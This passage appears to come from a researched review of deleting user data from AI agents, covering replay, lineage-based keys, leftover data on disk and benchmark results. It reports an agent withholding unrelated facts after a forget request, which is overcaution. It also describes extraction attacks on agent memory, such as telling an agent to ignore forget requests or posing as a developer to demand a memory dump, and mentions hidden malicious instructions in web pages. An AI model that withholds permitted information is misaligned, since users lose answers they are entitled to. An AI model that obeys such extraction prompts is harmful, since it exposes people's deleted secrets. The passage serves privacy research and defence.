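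The agent and its twin are identical before step τ because they began in the same state and received the same inputs, so the software can keep this part of the history. It can also restore the cache by cutting it off just before the code, since the cached numbers for each token depend only on that token and earlier ones.

The code may have affected every state from step τ onward, because step τ reads the code and each later step reads the whole state that the previous step produced. Alice may have spent most of the later steps planning a holiday, but proving that the code had no effect on them would require tracing the influence of single tokens through the model, which the proof assumes nobody can do. When Yao and colleagues cut only the code out of the cache, the agent still revealed the target in up to 93% of test episodes, and its actions differed more from the twin's than if they had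 deleted nothing.

This gives a minimum number of runs of F for exact removal. Suppose a method can only read what the system has stored and run F. In the worst case, the code changed every state from step τ onward, so the last stored state shared with the twin is R_{τ−1}. Each run of F moves the twin's history forward by one step, so getting from step τ − 1 to step T takes at least T − τ + 1 runs. Replay takes exactly that many.

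If the session has 1,000 steps and the code entered at step 900, replay takes 1,000 − 900 + 1 = 101 steps, while a full restart takes 1,000. If the code entered at step 10, replay takes 991 steps and saves only nine. Removing a mistake therefore takes few steps if someone notices it quickly, whereas models were usually slowest to unlearn what they had learned last.

The system keeps a graph of which sources the agent used for each thing it wrote, and uses it to find τ. It also saves checkpoints, which take up at most 4.4 kilobytes because they only point to places in the cache. During the replay, tools that only read information run again on a snapshot of their environment or return their logged results. Tools with outside effects run in simulation, and the system matches their call numbers against the log so that a payment doesn't go out twice. The request can also come from a security detector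 that flags a web page with hidden malicious instructions after the agent has read it, and replay can remove that page's influence in the same way.

### How replay performed

Yao and colleagues tested replay on 280 episodes from three benchmarks, mainly with a Llama model with 8 billion weights. In each episode, the agent encountered a target, such as a home address, and used it in an answer and often in a summary or plan. After each kind of deletion, they gave the agent a new task and checked whether the target appeared in its answer, tool calls or new memories. In the table, "distance" measures how much the agent's choice of tools and inputs differed from the twin's, so 0 is a perfect match.

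| Method | Leaks, personal facts | Leaks, identifiers from tools | Leaks, office, banking and travel tasks | Distance | Tokens recomputed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No deletion | 86% | 100% | 97% | 0.37 | 36 |
| Delete the memory record | 86% | 100% | 97% | 0.37 | 36 |
| Tell the agent to forget | 38% | 72% | 0% | 0.39 | 55 |
| Redact the source only | 84% | 94% | 39% | 0.33 | 200 |
| Remove the source and everything derived from it | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0.22 | 36 |
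| Full restart | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0 | 1,235 |
| Full restart with a cached beginning | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0 | 202 |
| Replay | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0 | 133 |

Deleting the memory record made no difference because the information to be forgotten was still in the running session. Agents instructed to forget it had a 0% leak rate on the office, banking and travel tasks, but only because those tasks never required the information. The same agents still revealed it when questioned, and asking an agent what it had been told to forget drew out the information 87 to 100% of the time.

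After source redaction, agents acted on a withdrawn preference in 80% of episodes. The agent had to choose between two similar providers, one of which the user had ruled out before withdrawing the objection. An agent that had never seen the objection avoided that provider 32% of the time, so the leftover preference accounts for 48 percentage points. After the memory record was deleted or the agent was told to forget, it avoided the provider every time. After replay, the rate was 32%, the same as for the agent that had never seen the objection.

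Replay recomputed about a ninth as many tokens as a restart from nothing, but two-thirds as many as a restart that reused the cache for the unchanged beginning of the session. Even this second saving came partly from the design of the test. Half of the turns after the target were unrelated to it, and the software had reliable information about which ones, so it could read them back in quickly instead of generating them again. When every later turn depends on the target, replay takes as much computation as a restart with a cached beginning.

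### What replay assumes

The exactness proof requires deterministic decoding, in which the model always produces the same output from the same input. Developers can set a model's "temperature" to zero so that it always picks the most likely next token, but *Same Request, Different Answer* (2026) explains that this does not guarantee identical output. Servers process requests in groups, and the grouping affects how the hardware rounds numbers. Reusing a cached beginning, as replay does, can also change the output.

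Deterministic serving exists but can be slow. In one test in *LLM-42* (2026), one request that needed deterministic serving cut the whole group's throughput by 56%. *CoRun* (2026) reports a method with 15 to 324% more throughput than the earlier approach.

Without determinism, replay still gives a guarantee, but a weaker one. The replayed steps never read the door code, so the twin could also have produced anything they produce. But an auditor can no longer check the result by looking for an exact match. When Yao and colleagues fixed the random choices, replay matched a full restart token for token in all 450 trials. When they let the choices vary, they detected no difference, which they acknowledge does not prove the two are equivalent.

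Replay also works only if the rest of the recorded history would have been the same without the target. This is a reasonable assumption for many tool results but not for people's messages. If Alice replied "yes, and it opens the back gate too", replay feeds that message back in even though it makes no sense in a history where she never mentioned a code. *SecondChance* (2026), a benchmark for recovery from errors, avoids the problem by having a simulated user respond afresh after each restoration, but an operator can't have a real customer redo the past month's conversations.

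Making the recording is feasible. *AgentRewind* (2026) describes software that logs an agent's prompts, outputs, tool calls and results, and can use the log to restore both the agent's context and its environment. But the log is another place where Alice's code is stored.

The last assumption is that the agent did nothing irreversible after step τ. If it has already texted the code to a courier, replay can't unsend the text. Restoring an agent can also cause new harm. According to *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026), a restored agent may word a request slightly differently, and the server may then treat it as a new one. The shop owner's customer could receive the same refund twice.

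### What stays on the disk

A thief who steals the server could read any data left on it without querying the agent. Sun, Guggenberger and Shastri (2026) explain in *Faults and Pitfalls in Implementing the Right to be Forgotten* that engineers have designed most storage systems for speed and reliability, so deletion is often slow or superficial. In earlier tests, making deletion immediate slowed two popular databases by up to 20%. Google Cloud allows itself 180 days to erase every copy.

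Sun and colleagues also found 205 decisions by European regulators on the right to erasure from the GDPR's first five years. Only five concerned a failure to pass a deletion on to every system. In one, the Swedish regulator reprimanded Rebtel Networks for sending marketing emails to an address it had agreed to erase. Such failures may be more common than that count suggests, since people notice an unanswered request much more easily than a leftover copy.

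Deleting an agent's memories can also leave their contents on disk. Ameur and colleagues gave mem0, the open-source memory layer, six messages containing three secrets. They searched for memories about each secret and deleted every match. No live memory mentioned a secret afterwards, but all three secrets were still on disk, in mem0's history table and in the database file behind its search index. Mem0 stored this data in SQLite, which normally marks a deleted row's space as free without overwriting it. Mem0's changelog also lists a fix for a reset command that had cleared only the history table and left old messages behind.

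Search indexes for embeddings can also retain deleted data. Many link each vector to its neighbours and follow these links to find similar ones. Removing a vector would break paths through the index, so the software often just hides it from search results. Chakraborttii, García Alvarado and colleagues (2026), in *Ghost Vectors*, deleted 500 of 5,000 Wikipedia passages from the database ChromaDB and then read all 500 vectors, almost unchanged, from its index file. The index type they tested in another library, FAISS, has no delete function.

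They then used a model that turns embeddings back into text. From deleted biographies of living people, it recovered about a quarter of the names and nearly half of the places. From synthetic medical records, it recovered half of the patients' surnames but no birth dates or record numbers, so this attack might not recover a five-digit door code. A thief who can guess the wording of a sentence can do better by testing possible secrets in it. Ameur and colleagues compared each leftover vector with 100 versions of the same sentence, only one of which contained the real secret, and the closest version was the right one for 26 of 35 secrets.

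Rebuilding the index removes the vectors from the current file, but not from existing backups. *SuperLocalMemory 4.0* (2026) describes a memory system that searches each of its stores again after a deletion and issues a sealed receipt, but the system doesn't erase backups or copies on other machines.

Destroying an encryption key makes the text it protects unreadable in every backup, wherever the backup is stored, provided that the system encrypted the text before backing it up and no copy of the key survives. Chakraborttii and colleagues propose one key per user for each period between deletions, and they recovered nothing after discarding the key. But they warn that a key deleted from SQLite can stay in the database's free space, as any deleted row can. *Agent Flight Recorder* (2026) points out that a system that computes its keys from a master key must also destroy or replace the master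 key, because anyone who holds it can compute the others again.

### Keys that follow the lineage

Destroying the key to Alice's message leaves the summary and profile entry readable, because they have their own keys. Linera, a system by Ameur and colleagues, solves this by computing each memory's key from the keys of its parents, the earlier records it came from.

This requires a rule for deciding what the parents are. Linera counts everything in the model's context when it wrote the memory: the new messages, the surrounding conversation and any older memories retrieved. Most of these will have contributed nothing, but the broad rule allows a proof. A model's output depends only on its context, its weights and chance. If neither Alice's message nor anything derived from it was in the context, the new memory can't have got her code from that message. The system only needs to log the prompt,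 not interpret how the model used it.

Every memory has a random number n, and the system holds a secret S. The keys are

key of a message = G(S, n)

key of a derived memory = H(keys of all its parents, G(S, n))

where G and H are one-way functions, which are easy to compute but infeasible to reverse. When Alice asks the agent to forget her message, the system destroys its ability to compute G(S, n) for that message. The summary's key can't be computed without the message's key, and the profile entry's key can't be computed without the summary's. The whole closure becomes unreadable at once, including the copies in backups, and nobody has to find any of it.

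The system uses a tree to delete one value of G while keeping all the others. The secret starts as a single value at the top, and each value produces two below it, down to the keys at the bottom. To forget the sixth of eight keys, the system retains the value above keys 1 to 4, the value above keys 7 and 8, and key 5, and destroys everything else. It can still derive the other seven keys from these three values, but not the sixth. Linera's tree has 32 levels, so each deletion adds at most 32 short values, a little over a kilobyte.

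Each derived memory also has its own G(S, n), so an operator can destroy a mistaken fact or bad lesson while keeping the messages it came from. Linera stores embeddings in small encrypted groups, and the key to each group depends on the keys of all its members.

The security proof covers an attacker who has seen every encrypted file the system ever wrote and later steals the current secret. This attacker cannot tell which of two texts of equal length a forgotten memory contained, except with negligible probability. The attacker can still see that the memory existed and how many other memories came from it. The proof assumes that the attacker never gets an old copy of the secret. An operator who backs up the secret together with the data would lose the protection, so Ameur and colleagues suggest keeping the secret in special hardware or a sealed file.

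To test the system, they planted secrets like Alice's door code in long conversations from the LoCoMo benchmark and had a Qwen model write the memories. They used a model with 1.5 billion weights on five conversations and one with 7 billion on all ten. They then deleted the messages containing the secrets and gave an attacker every file and the current keys.

| Method | Secrets recovered, smaller model (of 35) | Records erased, smaller model | Secrets recovered, larger model (of 71) |
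|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary deletion | 35 | 35 | 70 |
| One key per record, or per period | 22 | 35 | 67 |
| Linera, counting only the three most similar items as parents | 3 | 56 | 13 |
| Linera, counting everything the model saw | 0 | 526 | 0 |

A secret counts as "recovered" here even if the attacker only identified the right sentence among 100 or found a derived memory that mentioned the topic, such as a door code. Of the 67 secrets recovered with one key per record, 60 were readable word for word. With the narrower parent rule, only topics leaked. The simpler methods erased only the original message, as designed, so the test doesn't show how well they would work if the operator also searched for derived memories.

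### What the broad rule costs

Counting everything the model saw as a parent destroys many memories that never contained the secret. Suppose a memory depends on f turns of conversation, and people later delete a random share p of all turns. Each turn survives with probability 1 − p, and the memory survives only if all f turns do, which has probability

(1 − p)^f

If people delete 1% of turns, about 4% of memories based on four turns disappear (1 − 0.99⁴), compared with about 73% of memories based on 130 turns (1 − 0.99¹³⁰).

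Ameur and colleagues measured a loss of 3.8% when the larger model wrote memories from windows of four turns, and 73.0% when it wrote them from whole sessions and also read earlier summaries. The second result matches the 130-turn example partly by coincidence. The session memories depended on 181.5 turns on average, for which the formula gives a loss of 84%. But some depended on far fewer turns and were more likely to survive. Applying the formula to each memory separately predicts a loss of 77.2%, fairly close to the measurement.

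They also varied the window size with the smaller model on two conversations:

| Text the model saw when writing | Average turns behind a memory | Predicted loss at 1% | Measured loss at 1% | Measured loss at 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 turns | 2.0 | 1.9% | 2.0% | 18.6% |
| 4 turns | 3.8 | 3.7% | 3.9% | 33.0% |
| 8 turns | 7.0 | 6.8% | 7.0% | 51.7% |
| 16 turns | 11.7 | 11.0% | 12.0% | 66.8% |
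| Whole session and earlier summaries | 126.2 | 67.3% | 64.4% | 100.0% |

In existing software, deleting messages can remove most of an agent's memories. Mem0 shows its model the last ten messages whenever it extracts facts, so each new memory has those messages as parents, along with any older memories mem0 retrieves. When Ameur and colleagues combined mem0 with Linera and deleted two of six messages, only 1 of 11 memories survived. In a longer run, 3 of 130 survived.

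One remedy is to write memories from small windows and not show the model its earlier summaries. In these tests, this also improved the agent's answers, perhaps because the models had less text to condense. But the models copied 68 of 71 secrets word for word from small windows, compared with 60 from whole sessions. An operator who adopts small windows without lineage-based keys would make ordinary deletion slightly less effective.

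Another remedy is to have the model rewrite the lost memories from the surviving messages and memories. When memories were written from whole sessions, deleting 1% of turns lowered the larger model's answer score, which measures word overlap with the correct answer, from 27.8 to 13.8. Rewriting the memories of 169 sessions took 19 minutes and restored the score to 27.9. When memories were written from four-turn windows, the score fell only from 31.8 to 30.7, and rewriting the memories of 57 windows restored it completely.

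Rewriting is a partial replay, and it also requires the system to keep the original messages. It brings the agent closer to the never-saw-it standard than deletion does, because an agent that never saw the door code would still have a summary of that day, without the code. In Yao and colleagues' tests, deleting everything derived from the target without regenerating any of it stopped the leaks but left the agent's actions at a distance of 0.22 from the twin's.

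*Eternal Sunshine of the Spotless Mind* (Ohrimenko, 2026) independently proposes the same broad rule and a similar way to limit how much it deletes. Its system, DeLLM, deletes a message and every reply whose context contained it, directly or through other replies. Most chatbots include the latest exchange in every prompt, so under this rule deleting one message would also delete everything after it. DeLLM instead gives the model at most five earlier messages, chosen for their similarity to the user's question.

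Ohrimenko tested DeLLM on 100 invented people, each with ten facts. Before deletion, the system answered every question about the facts it would have to forget. Afterwards it answered 2.5% of them, and it still answered every question about the other facts. When the same models used ordinary memory and were asked to forget the facts, they still answered 96% and 98.5% of the questions. Searching for messages similar to the deleted fact and removing them worked poorly. When this method removed as much as DeLLM did, accuracy on the other facts fell to 25.8%. However, DeLLM's small context can also reduce accuracy. On 100 conversations between real people, one model's accuracy was 79% with DeLLM and 84% with the full context.

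### What neither method can remove

Replay and key destruction act on different parts of the agent. Replay repairs the running session and its cache but leaves old copies on the disk. Linera's key destruction makes copies on the disk unreadable, but its proof doesn't cover data in working memory at the moment of deletion. An operator who wants to meet both standards, that the agent ends up as if it never saw the code and that nobody can recover the code, would need something like both methods.

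Each method also relies on a complete record of what the model read. A tool that reads memory without going through the logging software would leave a gap in that record. *AfterDeleteBench* (2026), a benchmark with complete lineage by design, likewise found no recoveries after deleting the whole closure, but it describes this as an idealised upper bound. *Privacy Protection in Self-Evolving Personal Agents* (2026) cautions that the result does not show that prompts, adapters or skills were repaired.

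Alice may also have given her code in a message that her request doesn't cover. This can easily happen if the agent asks "Is it still 74200?" and she types the number again. The lineage graph then contains no link from her first message to her second. DeLLM has the same gap, and Ohrimenko suggests showing users everything the system plans to delete so that they can correct the list. Neither method removes facts that other records imply. Nor can either delete copies that the agent has already sent to a courier or a booking site, because the operator doesn't control the files or the keys there.

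Both proofs also assume that the model's weights are fixed and don't contain the secret. If the agent trained on Alice's message before she asked it to forget, restoring its earlier state would also require restoring its earlier weights.

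## Experiments on forget requests to agent memory

Replay and lineage-based keys are recent research proposals, and the memory systems developers commonly use have neither. Four benchmarks from 2026 tested how such systems handle deletion. When users asked in conversation for information to be deleted, the systems usually kept it or deleted other memories along with it. When researchers deleted the original message directly, the information often survived in a summary, or a model could work it out from other records. In all four benchmarks, researchers planted invented secrets so that they knew exactly what each agent had read.

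### Asking in conversation

Xie and colleagues built BEMULA, a set of 50 conversations between an invented user and an assistant, each from about 100 to 3,500 turns long. At 135 points, the user asks the assistant to forget something, in wording that ranges from a firm order to a polite hint.

| Type of request | Number | Example |
|---|---|---|
| One fact | 32 | A routine medical examination in December 2024 |
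| Several facts together | 23 | A plan to study critical care nursing, and a favourite cycling trail |
| A whole category | 26 | Everything about the user's finances |
| An inference the user never stated | 13 | How long the user has lived at the current address |
| A period | 20 | Everything from around June 2024 |
| A replacement | 21 | Italian restaurants instead of Thai, Mexican and vegetarian ones |

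After reading a conversation, the system answers questions in a new session using only its memory. Each conversation has a control version, identical except that small talk replaces every forget request and the assistant's reply to it.

Without the controls, an agent with a poor memory would look like one that forgets well. For example, the memory library LangMem, running with a compressed Qwen3 model, could recall only 22% of the target facts even when nobody had asked it to forget them. After a forget request, it would have answered "I don't know" to most questions only because it had never stored the answers. Xie and colleagues therefore count a fact as forgotten only if the agent could still give it in the control version. By that measure, LangMem with this model forgot 15% of the facts. Replacement requests are an exception because the agent has to give the new value.

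Other questions check for side effects and hidden copies. Three ask about facts that no request mentioned. Another tests whether the agent can still learn a new fact of the same kind, which Xie and colleagues call relearning. Five attack questions try to extract the deleted fact, for instance by asking for it indirectly, asking the agent to confirm a guess or telling it to ignore earlier requests to forget. The agent passes a request only if it answers all of these questions correctly.

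Xie and colleagues tested six memory systems with up to three language models. They also tested two of the models without a memory system, giving them the whole conversation in the context window. No combination passed more than two of the 135 requests, or 1.5%, and most passed none. The table shows three of the results.

| System and model | Target facts recalled in the control | Forgotten on request | Unrelated facts kept | Attacks resisted | Requests fully passed |
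|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mem0, GPT-5.6-Luna | 89.7% | 8.5% | 80.0% | 4.7% | 0% |
| LangMem, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 92.0% | 40.6% | 74.0% | 35.7% | 1.5% |
| Whole conversation, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 75.0% | 53.6% | 46.0% | 32.9% | 0.7% |

Most systems never applied the request to the memories they had stored. The simplest system saves every message and can't delete any, so it saved the request too. If Alice asked it to forget her door code, it would hold both the message with the code and her request to forget it. SimpleMem writes notes on each stretch of conversation once and never edits them. LightMem revises its notes only in a separate process that does not run during the conversation. A-MEM can rewrite an old note when a new message arrives, but it can't delete one. Mem0 can delete facts, but only when its own model selects deletion. With GPT-5.6-Luna, Mem0's wrong answers usually stated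 the value it had been asked to forget word for word.

LangMem was the only system that could delete memories during a conversation. This function is off by default, so Xie and colleagues turned it on. LangMem can delete only the memories it retrieves while processing the request, and it retrieves fewer of the right ones as the store grows. With GPT-5.6-Luna, it forgot 67% of the target facts in the shortest conversations and 22% in the longest. Requests to forget everything in a category or period were the hardest because they require finding many separate memories.

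Some agents instead deleted or refused too much. With GPT-5.6-Luna, LangMem kept only 20% of the unrelated facts, and it deleted one user's street address, which no request had mentioned. The 20% figure exaggerates the over-deletion, because an unrelated fact counts as kept only if the agent also recalls it in the control, and this version of LangMem recalled just half of the target facts there. The DeepSeek model that read the whole conversation had no store to delete from, yet it got 81 of 150 questions about unrelated facts wrong. In 66 of those cases it answered "I don't have that information," apparently because a request to forget one fact led it to withhold others.

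Replacements looked much better when judged only by whether systems gave the new value. With GPT-5.6-Luna and DeepSeek, every system did so at least 62% of the time. But the old value usually remained in memory, and no system resisted more than 31% of attacks. Simple attacks were usually enough, and systems that had kept the information revealed it most readily when asked an indirect question or asked to confirm or deny a guess.

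### How much weight the pass rate can bear

The all-or-nothing rule would give even a fairly good system a low score, so a pass rate of 1.5% does not necessarily mean total failure. A request about one fact comes with 11 questions. If a system answered each correctly 90% of the time, and its errors were independent, it would pass only 31% of such requests. A system that forgets a single unrelated fact also fails every request in the same conversation.

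The controls make the rule even stricter, because an agent gets credit for resisting an attack only if the same attack worked in the control version. A model that refuses every suspicious prompt, whether or not anyone has asked it to forget, therefore cannot pass. Some models do behave this way. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Deployment-Time Memorization in Foundation-Model Agents*, posed as a developer demanding a dump of the agent's memory and found that OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini never complied, even when the secret was in its prompt. A low score for resisting attacks may therefore include cases where the agent revealed nothing in either version.

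The separate scores for forgetting and retention are better evidence, but they are also low. The best combination forgot 53.6% of the target facts when asked for them directly, and it refused so often that it retained fewer than half of the unrelated facts. A language model graded the answers, but a human checker agreed with 98 of 100 verdicts, so grading errors are unlikely to explain the result.

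BEMULA covers only requests that users make in conversation. Xie and colleagues never call a system's delete function, because they want to know whether the agent can act on ordinary language. Their results therefore don't cover the delete buttons that many commercial assistants also provide. *Control-Plane Placement Shapes Forgetting* (Yang, 2026) tests explicit commands to delete or replace memories. After each command, a program checks whether the ten memories that the system retrieves for a relevant question still include the old text, and whether they include the text that should remain.

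In 1,000 simple cases, three systems with delete functions passed between 89 and 99.5%. A fourth, MemPalace, keeps everything by design and passed none. On 385 harder cases, the first three passed 63 to 68%. They had particular trouble deciding which record a command referred to. If someone had stored an account number with spaces and later typed it without spaces in a delete request, systems that relied on fixed matching rules almost always failed. Adding a language model to plan each deletion raised the pass rate to between 92 and 93%, at a cost of about $0.17 for all 385 cases. The size of the improvement is uncertain because the same model had drafted most of those cases. The improvement was 28 to 30 percentage points on the full set but only 12 to 18 on 77 cases written by outsiders.

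Both studies tested Mem0. It passed 68% of Yang's harder cases, but in BEMULA it forgot at most 17% of the target facts with any model. The two tests measure different things, so the gap does not isolate the effect of the delete command, though it is consistent with Xie and colleagues' explanation that a request made in conversation often never triggers a deletion. Yang's test is also more lenient because it counts a memory as forgotten once the system no longer retrieves it. The text could still be in Mem0's history table, where Ameur and colleagues found deleted memories.

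### What stays in the summaries

A delete command can remove the right message but leave copies that the agent made from it. To find out how often this happens, Chen and colleagues planted three random tokens, such as XQ7-VIOLET-3829, in each of 500 chat histories. They compared a memory that kept the user's messages unchanged with one that kept only key personal facts and another that kept a one-sentence summary of each session. They then tried to extract the tokens by asking for them directly, asking what the agent remembered about the user, and demanding a memory dump.

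Keeping only key facts protected many of the tokens. With agents running on Google's Gemma 3 12B, extraction succeeded on average 73% of the time from the original messages and 29% from the key facts. With GPT-4o-mini, the averages were 70% and 28%. Both are reductions of about 60%, but Chen and colleagues' abstract on the ICML website gives larger reductions of 76% and 64%. The agents' ability to answer questions about the user fell by only about five percentage points.

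The protection came mostly from the summarizing model leaving out random strings. Facts it could paraphrase survived almost as well as before. A summary may therefore drop Alice's door code but would probably keep a diagnosis, because such summaries are meant to preserve that kind of personal fact.

In a smaller test of deletion on 50 histories, Chen and colleagues removed the tokens only from the original messages. They could still extract about 20% of the tokens from the summaries, the same share as when they had deleted nothing. The 20% therefore reflects how often the model had copied a token into a summary.

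Rewriting the summaries from the cleaned messages brought the figure to zero, as did removing the token from every level of memory or replacing it with a redaction mark. The conference abstract reports this result only for the last two methods. Removing the tokens was easy because the researchers knew the exact string to look for. Mentions of an illness would be harder to find if the agent had described it in several ways.

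*AfterDeleteBench* uses a different kind of control to trace a recovered secret to its source. Each test compares two agents with the same background memories. One reads a message containing a secret, the software writes a summary, and the researchers then delete the message. The other goes through the same steps but with a harmless message. When the researchers asked a Qwen2.5 model with 7 billion weights for the secret, the first agent gave it exactly in 136 of 200 cases (68%). In a second set with unfamiliar names and wording, it did so in 128 of 200 (64%). The agents that never saw the secret got it right in none of the 400 cases, which rules out guessing.

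BEMULA's control agent knows the secret but receives no request to forget it, so the comparison shows whether the request changed anything. In *AfterDeleteBench*, the control agent never knew the secret, and the comparison shows that the answer came from the deleted message. This test is close to the never-saw-it standard, applied to one answer. But the benchmark has no agent that keeps the original message, so it can't show how much the deletion reduced recovery of the secret.

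The recovery rate of about two thirds is not an estimate of how often real summaries leak, because the software made these summaries by joining the old messages word for word. Any secret that a message had stated in full was therefore certain to be in the text the model read. Chen and colleagues' 20% is more informative, since a model wrote their summaries and could leave the token out. Most of the failures to recover a secret in *AfterDeleteBench* come from the quarter of cases in which separate records held parts of the secret, which the model never put together. In the other cases it recovered 91% of the secrets in the first set and 85% in the second.

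All three models in the benchmark are small and date from 2024. A stronger model would probably find a copied secret at least as reliably, though it might refuse more often to reveal it.

A mistake in the answer format hid leaks from two models, Mistral and Phi-3. The instructions told the models to put their answers inside a nested field, but the scoring program looked one level higher. Mistral and Phi-3 followed the instructions and scored zero. In a later run with the same mismatch, the researchers kept the full replies and found the exact secret in 77 of 104 from Mistral and 78 of 104 from Phi-3. Once the instructions matched the scoring program, the two models scored 72% and 75%. Qwen had often put its answer where the program looked despite the instructions, and its score fell from 70% to 62% after the correction. Auditors should read the replies as well as the scores before reporting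 that an agent revealed nothing.

The benchmark also tests a filter that stops an agent from saving a deleted secret again. The filter blocked every attempt, but the agent still revealed the secret in about two thirds of new sessions because the old summary remained.

### Working out a deleted fact from other records

Deleting every copy of a fact may not be enough if other records imply it. In another *AfterDeleteBench* experiment, each secret consisted of a region, a word and a number. Separate records held the three parts, and the agent had a rule for joining them, but the complete secret appeared nowhere in memory. The three models still produced it in 62 to 99% of cases. When the researchers left out the number, no model gave the full secret, but each gave the region and the word in at least 66% of cases. Such partial leaks can matter, because a thief who knows three digits of Alice's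 five-digit code has only 100 combinations left to try.

Ordinary records seldom come with a rule for combining them. Zhang and colleagues designed MemCut around evidence that looks like everyday business. Suppose that Alice's message with the door code is gone, along with everything derived from it, but three other records remain:

1. A message to her flatmate says that the door code is Alice's old postcode.
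2. A removal firm's invoice gives her old address, with the postcode 74200.
3. A mail-forwarding form gives the same address.

No single record reveals the code, but the first does when combined with either the second or the third. Each of these pairs is a sufficient set, a combination of records that implies the secret but no longer does if any of them is missing. To make the code impossible to work out, a deletion must remove at least one record from every sufficient set. A group of records that achieves this is called a cut. The invoice and the form together are a cut, but the message to the flatmate is the minimal cut because deleting it alone is enough.

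In symbols, a set of deleted messages X forgets the secret when

D ⊆ X and X ∩ S ≠ ∅ for every sufficient set S

where D is the set of messages that state the secret outright. The first condition removes the statement, and the second breaks every way of deducing it.

MemCut contains 456 secrets in 15 invented conversations, which average almost 2,900 turns and span one to three months. The researchers designed the evidence and used GPT-6 to phrase it as dialogue. A typical secret has eight pieces of evidence. No single piece reveals the secret, but about 16 combinations, called sufficient sets, do. The minimal cut, which is the smallest set of turns whose removal breaks every sufficient set, averages three turns and never exceeds five.

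The researchers first deleted only the messages that stated each secret and everything derived from them. Across five memory designs and four language models, the agents' own correct answers fell by 12 to 50 percentage points. This drop made the deletion look more effective than it was, because residual recovery was still 85 to 99% when the researchers gave the surviving evidence to the same models.

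They then allowed ten more deletions per secret, twice as many as the largest minimal cut requires. The system searched its memory with the user's request and retrieved 20 candidate turns. Deleting the ten highest-ranked turns left residual recovery at 48 to 86%. Having a language model choose which ten to delete left it at 39 to 76%.

Two further experiments show why so much remained. The table gives the results on 144 of the secrets, using a DeepSeek model and a store that retrieves individual turns.

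| Candidates retrieved | Turns deleted | Deleted turns that were not evidence | Residual recovery |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 10 | 5.5 | 52% |
| 20 | 20 | 15.5 | 51% |
| 60 | 10 | 4.5 | 40% |

Doubling the number of deletions barely helped, and almost all of the extra deletions removed harmless material. Searching more widely helped much more and caused slightly less damage. The 20 candidates contained only about half of a secret's evidence, so deleting more of them could not remove the other half.

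The search misses evidence because it looks for text that resembles the request. In one case, a user asks the agent to forget that a firm the company hired belongs to the finance chief's wife. The seven turns that support this conclusion ranked between 3rd and 141st in similarity to the request. Some of them ranked below turns such as a booking at a hotel with the same name as the firm and a note about a colleague with the wife's first name.

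The conclusion depends on several links, including the contract with the firm, the firm's ownership and the marriage. At least two turns support each link. With 20 candidates, the model deleted one turn about the contract and one about the ownership, but other turns still supported both links. With 50 candidates, it also found an invitation to a dinner that the couple were hosting and a booking for their wedding anniversary. Deleting both broke the link between the finance chief and the owner. Zhang and colleagues suggest following names from record to record instead of comparing wording, but they have not tested this for deletion.

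Secrets that connect several people or companies in this way were the hardest to remove, even though they had the smallest minimal cuts. In the four designs that don't retrieve whole sessions, the models recovered an average of 72% of them after the model-guided cleanup, compared with 24% of secrets that depend on adding up values, such as a debt that follows from several payments. Records of payments resemble a request about a debt, so the search finds more of them. Losing one value can also make the sum wrong.

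Residual recovery overstates what most attackers would achieve, because the researchers picked out the relevant records for the model. The model also only had to choose from four answers, although it could decline to answer and had to be right with the options in both orders. After the model-guided cleanup, agents using their own retrieval answered between 4 and 33% of the questions correctly. However, a thief with a copy of the store might not need to search it, because the conversations average about 116,000 tokens, which many current models can fit in a single prompt.

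The researchers also made sure that the evidence for every secret was complete. *MemLeak* (Wang and Zhang, 2026) gives an idea of what happens when stored facts are merely related. Wang and Zhang invented 113 people with 20 facts each and deleted half of the facts. When asked directly, systems that had actually deleted the text revealed less than 1% of it. A model that kept everything in its prompt, with an instruction to withhold the deleted facts, revealed 17%. A model could infer 18.3% of the deleted facts from the related text that remained.

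Pictures can also reveal deleted facts. In a test with 38 of these people, a model that could see images recovered 12% of the deleted facts from pictures that belonged to other facts, and none without the pictures. One person had deleted a preference for diving in warm tropical water, but the model could infer it from a dive watch, a coral reef and a tropical coastline in the remaining pictures. Having a model look for and delete related pictures reduced recovery to 2%, but also removed 21% of the pictures that people had wanted to keep.

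People may reasonably disagree about whether such inferences mean a deletion failed. Someone who deletes a remark about diving but keeps the holiday photographs may not mind what the photographs suggest. *Formalizing Data Deletion in the Context of the Right to be Forgotten* (2020) defines deletion much as the never-saw-it standard does, so MemCut's evidence could stay because it comes from other messages. But the definition also assumes that the deleted data has not influenced anything else in the store, unless the person deletes that too. An agent that writes summaries breaks this assumption all the time.

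If the person does want to prevent the inference, other information usually has to be deleted too. *Inference-Aware & Privacy-Preserving Deletion in Databases* (2026) describes the same conflict in ordinary databases, where deleting related values blocks an inference but makes the remaining data less useful. In BEMULA, an agent asked to forget an inference may either delete the facts behind it or keep them and stop drawing the conclusion.

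### Four meanings of "forgotten"

The four benchmarks differ in who carries out the deletion, what the model can read afterwards and what counts as a leak.

| Test | Who removes the information | What the model reads when questioned | When it counts as forgotten |
|---|---|---|---|
| BEMULA | The agent, after a request in conversation | Whatever the agent retrieves | The agent does not reveal it in any wording |
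| *AfterDeleteBench* | The researchers, who delete the original message | Everything left in memory | The agent does not submit the exact secret |
| Chen and colleagues | The researchers, who remove an exact string from some or all levels of memory | Whatever the agent retrieves | No reply contains the exact string |
| MemCut, residual recovery | The researchers, who delete the statement, and then a search or a model that picks further turns | All surviving evidence | The model can't pick the right answer from four options |

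Much of the difference in their results comes from what the researchers arranged to survive deletion. *AfterDeleteBench* guarantees that a complete copy of the secret survives in three quarters of the cases in its main test, and MemCut guarantees a complete trail of evidence for every secret, so recovery can be high in both. In Chen and colleagues' test, a copy survives only if the summarizing model happened to include the token, which limits recovery to about 20%. BEMULA's scores depend first on whether the agent deletes anything. The same system could therefore do well in one test and badly in another.

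Suppose that Alice's agent has deleted her message and cleaned its summaries, but still has the message to her flatmate and the removal firm's invoice. If someone asks for the door code and the agent answers that it is Alice's old postcode, *AfterDeleteBench* and Chen and colleagues' test would both score the code as forgotten, because the five digits are not in the reply. BEMULA's grader, which also counts paraphrases and partial answers, would record a leak. If the agent instead failed to retrieve the message to the flatmate and said it didn't know the code, BEMULA would also score the code as forgotten. MemCut's residual test would still give the model both records, and the model could then find the code in the invoice.

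## Experiments on agents that hold a fact in weights, memory and tools at once

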